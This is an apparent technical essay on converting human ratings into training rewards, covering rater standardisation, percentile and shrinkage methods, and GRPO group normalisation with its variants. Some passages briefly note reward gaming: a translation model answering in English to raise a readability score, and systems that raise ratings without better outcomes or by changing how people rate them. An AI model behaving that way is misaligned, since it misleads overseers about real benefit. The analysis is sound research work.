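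In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) studied how 3,358 people from an online marketplace for small tasks used rating scales. Participants rated their own wellbeing from 0 to 100 and answered 18 calibration questions designed to have the same true answer for everyone. People who gave higher numbers on the calibration questions also tended to report higher wellbeing, and people who used more of the scale on the calibration questions tended to use more of it on the wellbeing questions. An offset and a stretch described most people's scale use well.

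When Benjamin and colleagues removed the effects of random error and scale use, the variation in wellbeing between people fell by more than half. Yet they don't recommend standardising each person's answers, because it mixes differences in scale use with true differences in wellbeing.

Their alternative is hard to turn into a reward, because a learner usually needs a reward for each rating. With a realistic number of calibration questions, corrected scores for individuals are noisy and biased, so the researchers estimate averages and variances for groups instead. Only about three-fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all topics, so grey circles can't fully correct a mood rating. Barrington Leigh (2024) also found that some people don't use the full response scale, and that education helps to predict who they are. An offset and a stretch may not describe these people's scale use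 well.

Designers can also use vignettes, which are short descriptions of someone's life that every user rates. Vignettes are closer to the subject of a mood rating than circles are, but people's ratings may differ because they judge the life differently, not only because they use the scale differently. Benjamin and colleagues cite the economist Angus Deaton's worry that people differ in their empathy for the person described, or fill in missing details from their own situation. Someone who lives alone might imagine a widower's evenings differently from someone with a large family.

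An external outcome, such as sleep or days off work, can be measured without the rating scale. If user 2 sleeps badly after receiving B and user 1 sleeps equally well after both messages, that is some evidence that user 2's low rating reflects a real effect. This still requires assuming that sleep and mood are related in the same way for both people. Kaiser and Lepinteur list comparability between people, and within one person over time, among the continuing reasons for scepticism about survey scales.

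### One policy for everyone or one for each user

Raw ratings and z-scores lead to different choices because the app has to send both users the same message. If each user has a separate policy, the app can send B to user 1 and A to user 2. Standardising one person's ratings is an affine transformation, so it can't change which message that person rates higher on average.

Standardisation can still change how strongly each policy favours the user's preferred message. On the 0-to-1 scale, user 1's ratings of the two messages differ by 0.25 and user 2's differ by 1. With a KL penalty of τ = 0.25 and a reference policy that sends both messages equally often, user 1 would get their preferred message 73 percent of the time and user 2 would get theirs 98 percent of the time. After standardisation, both differences are 2, so the two policies favour the preferred messages equally. Comparisons between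 people also matter again if users share a limited resource, such as a counsellor who can make only one phone call.

Many systems fall between these cases because they train one policy on everyone's data but give it information about each user, such as age or recent ratings. The policy can treat user 1 and user 2 differently if this information distinguishes them, but otherwise it has to trade off one user's preference against the other's.

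Subtracting personal averages causes a further problem when an app has begun to personalise its messages. Suppose two people always rate message A 4 and message B 2. One has received A nine times and B once, so their average is 3.8. The other has received A once and B nine times, so their average is 2.2. Once these averages are subtracted, A's mean reward is 0.36 and B's is −0.36, so the gap between the messages has shrunk from 2 to 0.72. A regression that estimates the personal offsets and the message effects together would recover the full gap.

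### Giving everyone an equal say

Economists and philosophers have long asked how to compare welfare between people. In economics, a utility function assigns numbers to a person's preferences, but any affine transformation of those numbers represents the same preferences. We can say that Alice prefers coffee to tea twice as strongly as she prefers tea to water, but we can't determine from her utility function whether she prefers coffee to tea more strongly than Bob prefers beer to vodka.

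One proposal, the zero-one rule, gives each person's worst option a value of 0 and their best option a value of 1. The economist Amartya Sen objected that other rules look just as fair, such as giving the worst option 0 and making each person's values add up to 1.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) tentatively favour variance normalisation, which gives every person's values the same variance across the options, as dividing by each person's standard deviation does. They mostly discuss how someone should weigh competing moral theories, but consider their arguments relevant to comparing people too. They formalise the idea that everyone should have an "equal say" in two ways, and variance normalisation is the only rule they can derive from reasonable assumptions under both.

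A designer who wants every user to have an equal say in the choice of message has a reason to standardise each person's ratings, even if some users really do care more. But a designer who wants to reduce total distress has reason to give more weight to the people a message affects most.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also show that the result depends on which options go into the calculation. Narrow normalisation uses only the options in the current choice, and it can produce circular preferences. Suppose three users rate three messages as follows.

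| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Second user | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Third user | 3 | 1 | 5 |

If the app standardises the ratings of two messages at a time, A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. Broad normalisation, which uses all the options the app might face, gives a three-way tie.

Even so, an option that nobody wants can affect the result. If the original two users both give an extra message a rating of 1, user 1's z-scores for A and B become 0.39 and 0.98, and user 2's become 1.41 and −0.71. The mean is now 0.90 for A and 0.14 for B, so they are no longer tied. User 1 could restore the tie by falsely rating A as 1 too. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator on this work, any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one person decide everything can be manipulated by lying and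 affected by irrelevant options.

### Replacing ratings with percentiles

Z-scores correct for differences in raters' averages and spreads. If raters also space the points on the scale differently, a designer can instead use each rating's rank among that person's ratings. *ReasonEdit* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this to train a reward model for written critiques of edited images. Five trained raters scored each of the 113,898 critiques from 1 to 5 on logic, accuracy and usefulness, but the researchers excluded one rater who gave high scores to almost everything.

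The method first calculates a percentile for each rating:

percentile of x = share of the rater's ratings below x + half the share equal to x.

Suppose a lenient rater gives 10 percent 1s, 10 percent 2s, 20 percent 3s, 40 percent 4s and 20 percent 5s. A 4 from this rater has a percentile of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.60. A stricter rater gives 20 percent 1s, 40 percent 2s, 20 percent 3s, 10 percent 4s and 10 percent 5s, so a 3 from them has a percentile of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.70. A critique that gets a 4 from the lenient rater and a 3 from the stricter one has an average percentile of 0.65.

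The method then applies the probit function, which finds the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. The critique's percentile of 0.65 gives a reward of 0.39. A percentile of 0.50 gives 0, and percentiles close to 0 or 1 give large negative or positive rewards, so the rewards have no fixed bounds. The spacing between scale points depends on how often each rater uses them.

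Percentiles suit this task because all the raters saw the same critiques, so a stricter rater's lower scores can't be due to worse material. The raters also judged an output rather than reporting how much it had helped them. For mood ratings, percentiles have the same drawback as z-scores. In the two-user example, each user's lower rating has a percentile of 0.25 and their higher one 0.75, so A and B both average 0.50 and tie again.

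Chen and colleagues report that the other raters' scores matched a left-out rater's slightly better with this method than with raw averages or z-scores. They don't give the size of the difference or compare models trained on the three kinds of reward.

### Correcting each person's scale partway

Standardisation works poorly when someone has given only a few ratings, because the average and standard deviation of those ratings may be far from the person's usual values. Per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage (PEBS) addresses this by giving a person's own ratings more weight as they accumulate. Raj's workshop paper *PEBS* (2026) applies the method to a reward model's predictions.

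The method starts with one reward model for everyone. For each rater, it fits a straight line that converts the model's score for a response into that person's rating:

predicted rating = slope × model score + offset.

The slope plays the role of stretch. Next, the method estimates how uncertain each person's slope is, which depends on the noise in the ratings, the number of ratings and how much the model's scores vary. It also estimates how much slopes really differ between people, by taking the variance of the fitted slopes and subtracting the part that uncertainty would explain. The weight on a person's own slope is

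weight = variance between people / (variance between people + uncertainty of this person's slope),

and the final slope is

weight × own slope + (1 − weight) × average slope.

We pull each person's offset towards the average in the same way. For example, Raj estimates that people's offsets have a variance of 115.7 on a 0-to-100 scale, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 23.5. If we centre the model's scores for each person, the error in an offset after five ratings has a variance of 23.5² / 5, or about 110, so the person's own offset gets a weight of 0.51. If that offset is 80 and the average is 60, the final offset is about 70. After 20 ratings, the weight is 0.81 and the final offset is about 76.

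Raj tested this on the chatbot ratings in PRISM by fitting the lines to part of each person's ratings and predicting the rest. The test required at least six ratings per person, which 1,394 of the 1,500 participants had.

| Method | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| Reward model without a correction | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

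PEBS reduced the error by 8.58 percent compared with fitting one line for everyone. Fitting a separate line for each person achieved most of that reduction, and shrinkage added only 0.40 points. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46 percent, while correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning whether each person generally gives high or low ratings. This helped even when Raj shuffled the model's scores so that they carried no information.

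PEBS needed about five ratings per person to beat a single line fitted to everyone, and it did worse than that line with around three. Fitting a separate line to each person without shrinkage needed 20. PEBS made predictions worse for 392 people, or 28.1 percent of raters. It pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average, which makes predictions worse for those who do use the scale unusually. Demographic groups could not replace individual ratings, because only gender was reliably linked to people's offsets, and it explained less than 2 percent of the variation in them.

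PEBS didn't change how often the reward model identified which of two responses a person preferred. The figure was 68.34 percent with and without it. This had to happen if every slope was positive, because an affine transformation keeps one person's predicted ratings in the same order. (One person's slope was slightly negative, but that didn't affect the result.)

A lower prediction error also doesn't show that a designer should remove these personal differences from the reward. PEBS can predict someone's ratings equally well whether a steep slope comes from a habit of giving extreme answers or from strong feelings. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in values, because it was much larger than rating noise could explain, but persistent habits of answering could also produce that much variation. If the differences are in values, dividing by the slopes would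 remove information that the designer may want to keep.

The results on other data were mixed. The error fell by 9.66 percent on the harm ratings in PluriHarms, but by only 0.47 percent on MultiPref, where people gave preferences on a five-point scale. Raj also tried the method with reward models trained to judge how coherent responses were. It reduced errors by 42 percent with a model called Phi-3-medium-14B, but increased them by 171 percent with Llama-3-8B and 110 percent with Yi-1.5-34B. Errors also rose by about 60 percent in two runs with models that use only part of their network at a time. These tests didn't involve differences between people, since the dataset doesn't identify its raters and Raj treated five qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters.

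Only one test used PEBS scores as the reward while training a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Raj reports that training with the uncorrected reward collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from the reference reached 1.0, while training with PEBS did not collapse and scored 2.16 points higher with a judge. The paper describes this test in a single sentence and doesn't give the number of prompts or training runs, so the result is weak evidence that the correction makes training safer.

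### Fixed baselines and running averages

A designer can also subtract what was normal for each person before the system started. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reward in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, in a trial with 13,463 Fitbit users. The reward was based on step counts instead of ratings, but the same questions about comparing people apply.

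The learner chose one of twelve kinds of message each day, combining six themes with two delivery times. The reward was

(steps in the 24 hours after the message − baseline steps) / baseline steps.

The baseline was the person's average over the 30 days before the study, calculated separately for weekdays and weekends and for the two delivery times. Walking 1,000 extra steps gives a reward of 0.20 for someone who usually walks 5,000 steps and 0.40 for someone who usually walks 2,500.

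Dividing by the baseline therefore gives more weight to inactive people's steps. Suppose one message adds 1,000 steps for a person with a baseline of 7,500 and none for a person with a baseline of 2,500, while a second message adds 500 steps for the less active person and none for the more active one. The first message adds more steps in total but has a lower mean reward (0.07 versus 0.10). Favouring less active people may be sensible for health, but the trial's main outcome was the change in steps, which counts everyone's steps equally.

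In the first month, people whose messages the learner chose walked 296 more steps a day, relative to their baselines, than people who got no messages, and 218 more than people who got random ones. In the second month, these leads fell to 210 and 147 steps. The lead over random messages was no longer statistically significant, and the trial's other three primary comparisons weren't significant either. The analysis covered only the 7,711 people with enough data. The trial didn't test other rewards, so it can't show whether the baseline helped.

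A fixed baseline can give a system credit for changes it didn't cause. The people who got no messages also walked about 390 more steps a day in the first month than before the study. Such an increase doesn't distort the choice between messages if it affects all of them equally, but it would make a useless message look better than sending none. For ratings, a baseline can also become outdated because people start to use the scale differently. When Benjamin and colleagues surveyed people again, typically after seven weeks, nearly 90 percent of the variation in stretch had persisted, but only about half of the variation in offset had.

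Replacing the fixed baseline with a running average allows for changes in a person's ratings, but it also makes the reward for a lasting improvement fade. Suppose someone's mood rating was 2 before they used an app, and the running average moves a tenth of the way towards each new rating. If their mood rises to 4 and stays there, the reward is 2 on the first day, 1.8 on the second and less than 0.1 after a month. With a fixed baseline, it would stay at 2.

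Each reward is ten times the change it causes in the running average. The rewards over a course of messages therefore add up to ten times the final average minus the first, and the averages in between hardly affect the total.

| Mood ratings over 60 days | Total with a fixed baseline of 2 | Total with a running average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 every day | 120 | 20.0 |
| 2 for 40 days, then 4 for 20 days | 40 | 17.6 |

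With the running average, a learner that maximises the total gets little extra reward for making someone feel better on the first day instead of the forty-first. The problem is smaller for a learner that only compares messages sent at about the same time, because the same average applies to all of them. To track lasting improvement while allowing for changes in how people use the scale, a designer could keep the original baseline and ask people to re-rate the same anchor items every few weeks.

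## What happens when rewards are standardised within each training group?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, standardises rewards by prompt instead of by person. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and a reward model, an automatic checker or a person gives each answer a reward. The learner then computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

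It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, usually under a KL penalty.

Subtracting the group mean takes little computation and provides a baseline, which makes updates less variable without changing their average direction. Other methods train a second network to estimate the baseline. Dividing by the group's standard deviation has larger side effects. Standardising cancels any affine conversion applied to the whole group, so the resulting rewards are the same whether ratings run from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 1. But the standard deviation varies between prompts, so the same difference in rating can produce a large update on one prompt and a small one on another.

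### Two groups with the same advantages

Suppose the model writes four answers to each of two prompts.

| | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close group | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.5125 | 0.0217 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| Wide group | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

In the wide group, the best answer is a full scale ahead of the others. In the close group it is ahead by 0.05, or a fifth of a point on a 1-to-5 scale. If five people rate each answer, one person choosing 4 instead of 3 creates that gap. Standardised rewards still reinforce the best answer equally strongly in both groups. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would give the best answer an advantage of 0.0375 in the close group and 0.75 in the wide one, 20 times as large. Because scaling a reward up has the same effect as scaling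 the KL coefficient down, standardising also makes the KL penalty effectively 20 times weaker for the close group's prompt than for the wide group's.

If the four close answers are equally good, pushes caused by random rating errors still cancel over many groups, but a consistent bias in the reward keeps pushing the model in the same direction. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in image-generation models. Reward models often gave nearly identical scores to similar images, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation turned trivial gaps into large advantages. With one reward model, scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With another, the colours became oversaturated. These biases came from the reward models, and the division made the resulting updates much larger.

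Standardising can also give too little weight to groups whose rewards vary widely. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) trained a planner for self-driving cars with rewards for safety, comfort, progress and obeying the speed limit. After the planner had learned from human driving, nearly 80 percent of its groups of planned routes contained no safety violation, so the rewards in those groups differed mostly because of things like comfort. Standardising gave these small differences about as much influence as the difference between a collision and a safe route.

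### Why success-or-failure rewards lead to an arcsine

For rewards of 0 or 1, we can work out what the division makes the learner maximise. If the model succeeds on a prompt with probability p, its mean reward is p and the standard deviation of its rewards is √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting the mean leaves the average update pointing along ∇p, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation changes this to

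∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, because

d/dp (2 arcsin √p) = 2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)).

GRPO with large groups therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over all prompts. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, maximises the average of p. Bay and Yearick (2026) set out this result in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* and credit it to Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

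The arcsine gives more weight to prompts on which the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

| Rise in success rate | Gain under Dr. GRPO | Gain under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 percent | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 50 to 55 percent | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 90 to 95 percent | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Standardising rewards within each group can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy succeeds 60 percent of the time on one prompt and 90 percent on another, while a rival succeeds 50 percent and 98 percent of the time. Dr. GRPO favours the first policy, which has an average success rate of 75 percent against the rival's 74. GRPO's objective favours the rival, by 2.21 to 2.14. If one policy could solve every prompt, both methods would favour it, so the difference matters only when limited model capacity or training time forces a trade-off between prompts.

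Prompts near the extremes still get smaller updates than evenly split ones. Bay and Yearick show that when k of G answers are right, GRPO's update is exactly

[√(k(G − k)) / G] × (average direction of right answers − average direction of wrong answers),

where an answer's direction is the change in the model's settings that would make it more likely. The number in square brackets is the group's standard deviation, and for Dr. GRPO it is squared. If the difference between the directions is equally large, a group with one right answer in eight gets an update 66 percent as large as an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44 percent as large under Dr. GRPO. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, neither method learns anything from the group.

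To see how much this matters on real prompts, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems that the language model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. In very large groups, problems that the model solved less than 10 or more than 90 percent of the time would account for 24.7 percent of GRPO's total update and 13.9 percent of Dr. GRPO's. The difference is smaller in groups of ordinary size, because all the answers to such a problem often get the same mark. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0 and 14.3 percent.

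In the simulation, the extra weight also helped the model learn hard problems faster. After 150 steps, its average success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems was 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. But each problem had its own parameter, so improving on one never made the model worse at another. The simulation therefore did not test the trade-offs that a real language model would face.

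### What changes with graded ratings

The mean determines the standard deviation when rewards are success-or-failure, but not when they are graded ratings. If one prompt's answers all get about 3 out of 5 and another's get 1s and 5s equally often, both prompts can have a mean of 3, but the first has a standard deviation close to 0 and the second has one of 2. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to prompts whose answers get similar ratings, wherever those ratings are on the scale. It also no longer maximises any function of the mean reward alone.

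Exact ties are also rarer with a reward model than with a checker. If a checker marks four equally good answers as right, the group has no effect on training. A reward model that predicts ratings to several decimal places will almost always score them differently, and standardisation turns that difference into a full-sized update.

In small groups, dividing by the standard deviation can make the learner favour the option with the lower mean rating. Suppose again that message A always gets a 3, while message B gets a 4 with probability 0.55 and otherwise a 1, so A has the higher mean (3.0 against 2.65). In a group containing one of each, the higher-rated message always gets an advantage of 1 and the other −1, as in per-person standardisation. B gets the higher rating 55 percent of the time, so its average advantage is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, and the learner sends B more often. If we subtract the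 mean without dividing, B's average advantage on the 0-to-1 scale is −0.044, and the learner correctly favours A.

With groups of two, GRPO thus learns from how often an option wins and not by how much, as it would from simple comparisons. The problem shrinks in large groups, where a single rating hardly changes the standard deviation. It doesn't arise in groups of two with success-or-failure rewards, because the difference between two options' chances of winning equals the difference between their success rates.

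### The bias among mixed groups

A small group also gives an imprecise estimate of the prompt's mean reward. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error is systematic if we look only at groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem and writes eight answers. All eight are wrong 43 percent of the time, and those groups provide no training signal. The remaining groups contain at least one right answer, so their average success rate is 0.1 / 0.57, or about 0.18, instead of 0.10. The baseline is therefore too high, and advantages are too low on average. On easy problems the baseline is too low, so wrong answers get too small a penalty.

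Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix this. If calculated from the true success rate, the standardised advantage of a right answer in this example would be 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, but the largest possible value in a group of eight is √7, or about 2.65. Yang and colleagues also extend the result to graded rewards. If training uses only groups in which at least two rewards differ by more than a set amount, the mean reward in those groups can differ from the prompt's overall mean.

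This doesn't show that the learner moves in the wrong direction. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the group mean is unbiased before the selection. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong contribute an update of zero. With those zeros included, the average update without division by the standard deviation is the correct one multiplied by (G − 1)/G, a factor that is the same for every prompt. If a designer instead keeps sampling answers to the same prompt until a group is mixed, hard prompts would get more weight rather than less. The problem in the example would get 1 / 0.57, or about 1.76, times its usual weight.

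HA-DW, the researchers' correction, compares each group's success rate with a running estimate of the model's ability. If the group's rate is 0.125 and the estimate is 0.50, the difference is 0.375. Apart from a constant factor, HA-DW then multiplies the advantages of right answers by e^0.375, or 1.45, and those of wrong answers by e^−0.375, or 0.69. When the group's rate is above the estimate, it strengthens the penalty for wrong answers instead.

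Yang and colleagues added HA-DW to GRPO and two related methods and trained three language models with each. Average scores on five maths benchmarks rose in all nine cases, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. For one model trained with GRPO, the average rose from 46.5 to 48.7, and it still reached between 47.8 and 48.1 when a fixed value of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 replaced the running estimate. These gains suggest that emphasising rare successes helps, but they may not come from removing a bias, since the correction also changes which prompts matter most.

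### Several ratings for each answer

People may rate an answer on several qualities, such as accuracy and warmth. The learner can add up the ratings and standardise the total, or standardise the ratings for each quality and then add them up. The two methods can lead to different behaviour.

We can reuse the rewards from the close and wide groups as accuracy and warmth ratings for the same four answers, reordered so that the answer rated most accurate is not the one rated warmest.

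| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Warmth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Advantage if we add first | −0.50 | −0.62 | −0.62 | 1.73 |
| Advantage if we standardise first | 1.15 | −1.15 | −1.15 | 1.15 |

Adding the accuracy and warmth ratings before standardising makes the reward depend almost entirely on warmth, and training discourages the most accurate answer. Standardising each rating first gives the two qualities equal influence, so answers 1 and 4 tie. But answer 1's position depends on a gap of 0.05, which may be a rating error.

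Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that when rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the final advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √26, so the correlations are 1/√26 and 5/√26, or 0.20 and 0.98. Standardising the rewards separately before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

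The researchers trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, using automatic scores for accuracy and readability. The readability scores varied more. With GRPO, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case it avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. When the researchers standardised the two scores separately, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66. A language model acting as a judge preferred the resulting translations to the untrained model's 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.6 percent for GRPO and 42.6 percent for Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO did worse than separate standardisation because the more variable score still dominates the total when the division is left out.

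The judge also preferred separate standardisation for the other two models tested on Japanese. For one of them, it preferred the new translations 88.8 percent of the time even though the accuracy and readability scores had hardly changed, so those two scores can't explain the whole improvement.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that adding the scores for separate criteria before standardising them also discards information. Suppose two answers are scored on two yes-or-no criteria. If one answer meets neither and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other meets both, they are 0 and 2. Standardising the totals gives −1 and 1 in both cases. Standardising each criterion before adding gives −1 and 1 in the first case, and −2 and 2 in the second. GDPO then standardises these sums across the whole batch of prompts, which controls their overall size while keeping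 this difference.

Standardising each reward separately removes any priorities that the designer has built into the size of the rewards. Multiplying every accuracy rating by 10 has no effect, so the designer has to apply weights after standardisation. Liu and colleagues found that even large weights may fail when one quality is much easier to improve than another, because the model still improves the easier one. They had more success when the easier reward counted only if the harder one had reached a threshold. For example, a chatbot's answer could earn a reward for brevity only if it is correct.

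### When the reward depends on the other answers

So far, each answer's reward has depended only on that answer. A designer who wants variety might also give answers a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the group mean from these rewards changes the objective, whether or not they are also divided by the group's standard deviation.

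If a group contains two answers, a bonus for differing from each other goes to both. Subtracting the mean removes it from both, so the bonus gives the model no incentive to vary its answers. In a larger group of G answers, the average update counts an answer's own reward in full and its effect on the others' rewards with a weight of −1 / (G − 1), whereas maximising the group's total reward would require a weight of +1. GRPO therefore trains the model to produce answers that outscore the others in their group. Compared with training on the group's total reward, a bonus that depends on pairs of answers has no influence in groups of two, a third of the influence in groups of four, and three-sevenths in groups of eight.

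Gao and colleagues tested this on survey questions. A language model answered as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, with the aim of reproducing how often people there gave each answer. The reward for an answer was twice the share of people who gave it, minus the share of the other answers in the group that matched it. Suppose 60 percent of people say yes. In a group of two with one yes and one no, the rewards are 1.2 and 0.8, so training favours yes. If both answers are yes, both get 0.2, so nothing discourages the repetition, and the model eventually always says yes.

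With groups of two, GRPO raised the average squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, and dividing by the standard deviation didn't help. With groups of four and eight, the error stayed at about 0.18. Team-GRPO, a proposed alternative, credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's mean reward. It reduced the error to 0.08 with groups of two and to about the same level with larger groups. It needs no extra model calls when the bonus comes from pairwise comparisons, but a judge that scores the whole group at once has to rescore it with each answer left out in turn. Its updates also vary more than those of a comparable method.

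Rating each answer on its own avoids this problem. It can return if people rate answers side by side and mark one down because another is similar. A designer who only wants the best single answer may want answers to compete within the group.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to leave out the division, as Dr. GRPO does. Tang and colleagues subtract the group mean and then divide every group by the same constant. With a constant of 0.433, the wide group's advantages stay the same, while the best answer's advantage in the close group drops from 1.73 to 0.09. Safety violations then outweigh small differences in comfort. However, the reward scale matters again, so the designer has to choose it together with the KL coefficient and learning rate. The model also learns more slowly from small but real differences. Liu and colleagues used two rewards to train a model to use software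 tools. Without the division, the model did well on correctness but did not reliably learn the required format.

A designer can also set a minimum for the standard deviation that we divide by. With a minimum of 0.10, the close group's advantages become −0.125, −0.125, −0.125 and 0.375, and the wide group's don't change. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) suggests filtering out prompts whose results have nearly equal rewards. This wastes answers already generated, and it can introduce the selection effect that Yang and colleagues describe. Both approaches require the designer to decide which differences are too small to matter, and to change that threshold if the reward scale changes.

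Collecting more ratings of each answer reduces random error, but detecting a small gap takes many ratings. The close group's gap of 0.05 equals 0.2 points on the 1-to-5 scale, and the app in the earlier example needed 200 ratings of each message to detect a gap of that size. Four answers to one prompt would therefore need 800 ratings, and the model writes new answers that need rating at every step. If the answers are equally good, extra ratings don't help, because they shrink the errors and the group's standard deviation by the same factor, which leaves the advantages just as large.

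Instead of scoring each image, Pref-GRPO has a model compare every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. This helps if the model judges pairs more reliably than it scores single images, and the paper reports better images with fewer signs of the earlier problems. But a group of eight needs 28 comparisons instead of eight scores. If the model ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 whether the images are nearly identical or very different, so the size of the differences still has no effect on the rewards.

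Shrinkage deals with imprecise group means. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EBPO*, pull each group's baseline towards the average reward across all prompts:

baseline = (1 − S) × group mean + S × overall mean,

S = (variance within groups / G) / (variance within groups / G + variance between group means).

Suppose the variance within groups is 0.16, the variance between group means is 0.10 and each group has eight answers. Then S, the weight on the overall mean, is (0.16 / 8) / (0.16 / 8 + 0.10), or one-sixth. If every answer to a prompt is wrong and scores 0, and the overall mean is 0.6, the baseline is one-sixth of 0.6, so each answer is 0.1 below it. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from this group. EBPO then standardises across the whole batch, so a group with a small spread is no longer divided by its own small standard deviation. In a reported test with groups of eight, EBPO beat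 GRPO by more than 11 percent.

The trade-off is that EBPO's baseline is deliberately biased towards the overall mean. When every answer in a group is wrong, EBPO also discourages them all without showing what a better answer would look like. With human ratings, a group of 2s might mean that the answers were poor or that the rater was strict, and EBPO would discourage the answers in both cases.

A dead zone ignores small differences altogether. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, use one to train software agents, which fix faults in code by reading files, editing them and running tests. When several attempts fail the final tests, the model that made them compares them in pairs and judges which made more progress. The researchers fit a score to each attempt with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, standardise the scores within the set of failed attempts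 and calculate

u = sign(z) × tanh(max(|z| − 0.5, 0) / 0.5).

Scores within 0.5 of the average become 0, and tanh limits the rest. For example, z-scores of −1.3, −0.1, 0.3 and 1.1 become −0.92, 0, 0 and 0.83. The method then centres the non-zero values and rescales them so that the largest has a size of 1, which gives −1, 0, 0 and 1. It multiplies these by 0.15, so a failed attempt gets at most 0.15, while a successful one gets 1.

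On SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software faults, a 14-billion-parameter model fixed 34.7 percent of the faults after 400 training steps, up from 32.1 percent. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 34.4 to 35.5 percent after 270 steps, which is within the variation between repeated evaluations. Random bonuses of the same size didn't reproduce the gains. The comparisons take extra computing time but don't require new attempts at the tasks. The model itself was the judge, and it also saw a correct solution, which people rating a chatbot's answers usually don't have.

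Wu and colleagues standardise the scores before applying this dead zone, so it would not separate the close group from the wide one. Their formula for the standard deviation divides by one less than the number of attempts, which gives both groups z-scores of −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. The three lower scores fall inside the dead zone. The method then centres the remaining score on its own average, which makes it 0, so every answer in both groups gets a bonus of 0. Standardising can also remove the limit of 0.15. If all four attempts fail and get −0.15, 0, 0 and 0.15, dividing by the group's population standard deviation gives −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

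A dead zone, which ignores small differences between people's ratings, would have to come before standardisation. Ignoring gaps of less than 0.10 in the original rewards would remove the close group's gap of 0.05 and keep the wide group's gap of 1. It would also remove real improvements smaller than 0.10.

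## Why can a higher rating stop meaning a better outcome, and does capping the reward help?

Even if software converts ratings into rewards without distortion, training can raise the ratings while the outcome fails to improve or gets worse. Training can favour options that people consistently overrate. Raters may be unable to see some of what matters, or may answer before the benefits appear. A system can also change how people rate it, or who remains to rate it. These problems need different remedies, and capping the reward helps with only some of them.

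### Choosing the best-looking option

Suppose an app has 100 possible messages, and each one's average rating is the sum of its real benefit and an error:

proxy = outcome + error.

The outcome and the error are independent, and each follows a bell curve across messages with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 100 draws from such a curve is 2.51 on average. The proxy is the sum of the outcome and the error, so its standard deviation is √2, and the highest-scoring of 100 messages scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5 on average. Because the outcome and the error vary equally, each contributes half of that score on average, or about 1.8.

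Choosing by ratings still helps, because a message picked at random would have an average outcome of 0. But the winner's outcome is only half its score, and the message with the best outcome would average 2.5. With 10,000 messages, the winner scores 5.4 and its outcome is 2.7, so more selection improves the outcome in this case but also widens the gap between outcome and score. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the highest-rated of 100 messages scores 7.9, but its outcome is only 0.8.

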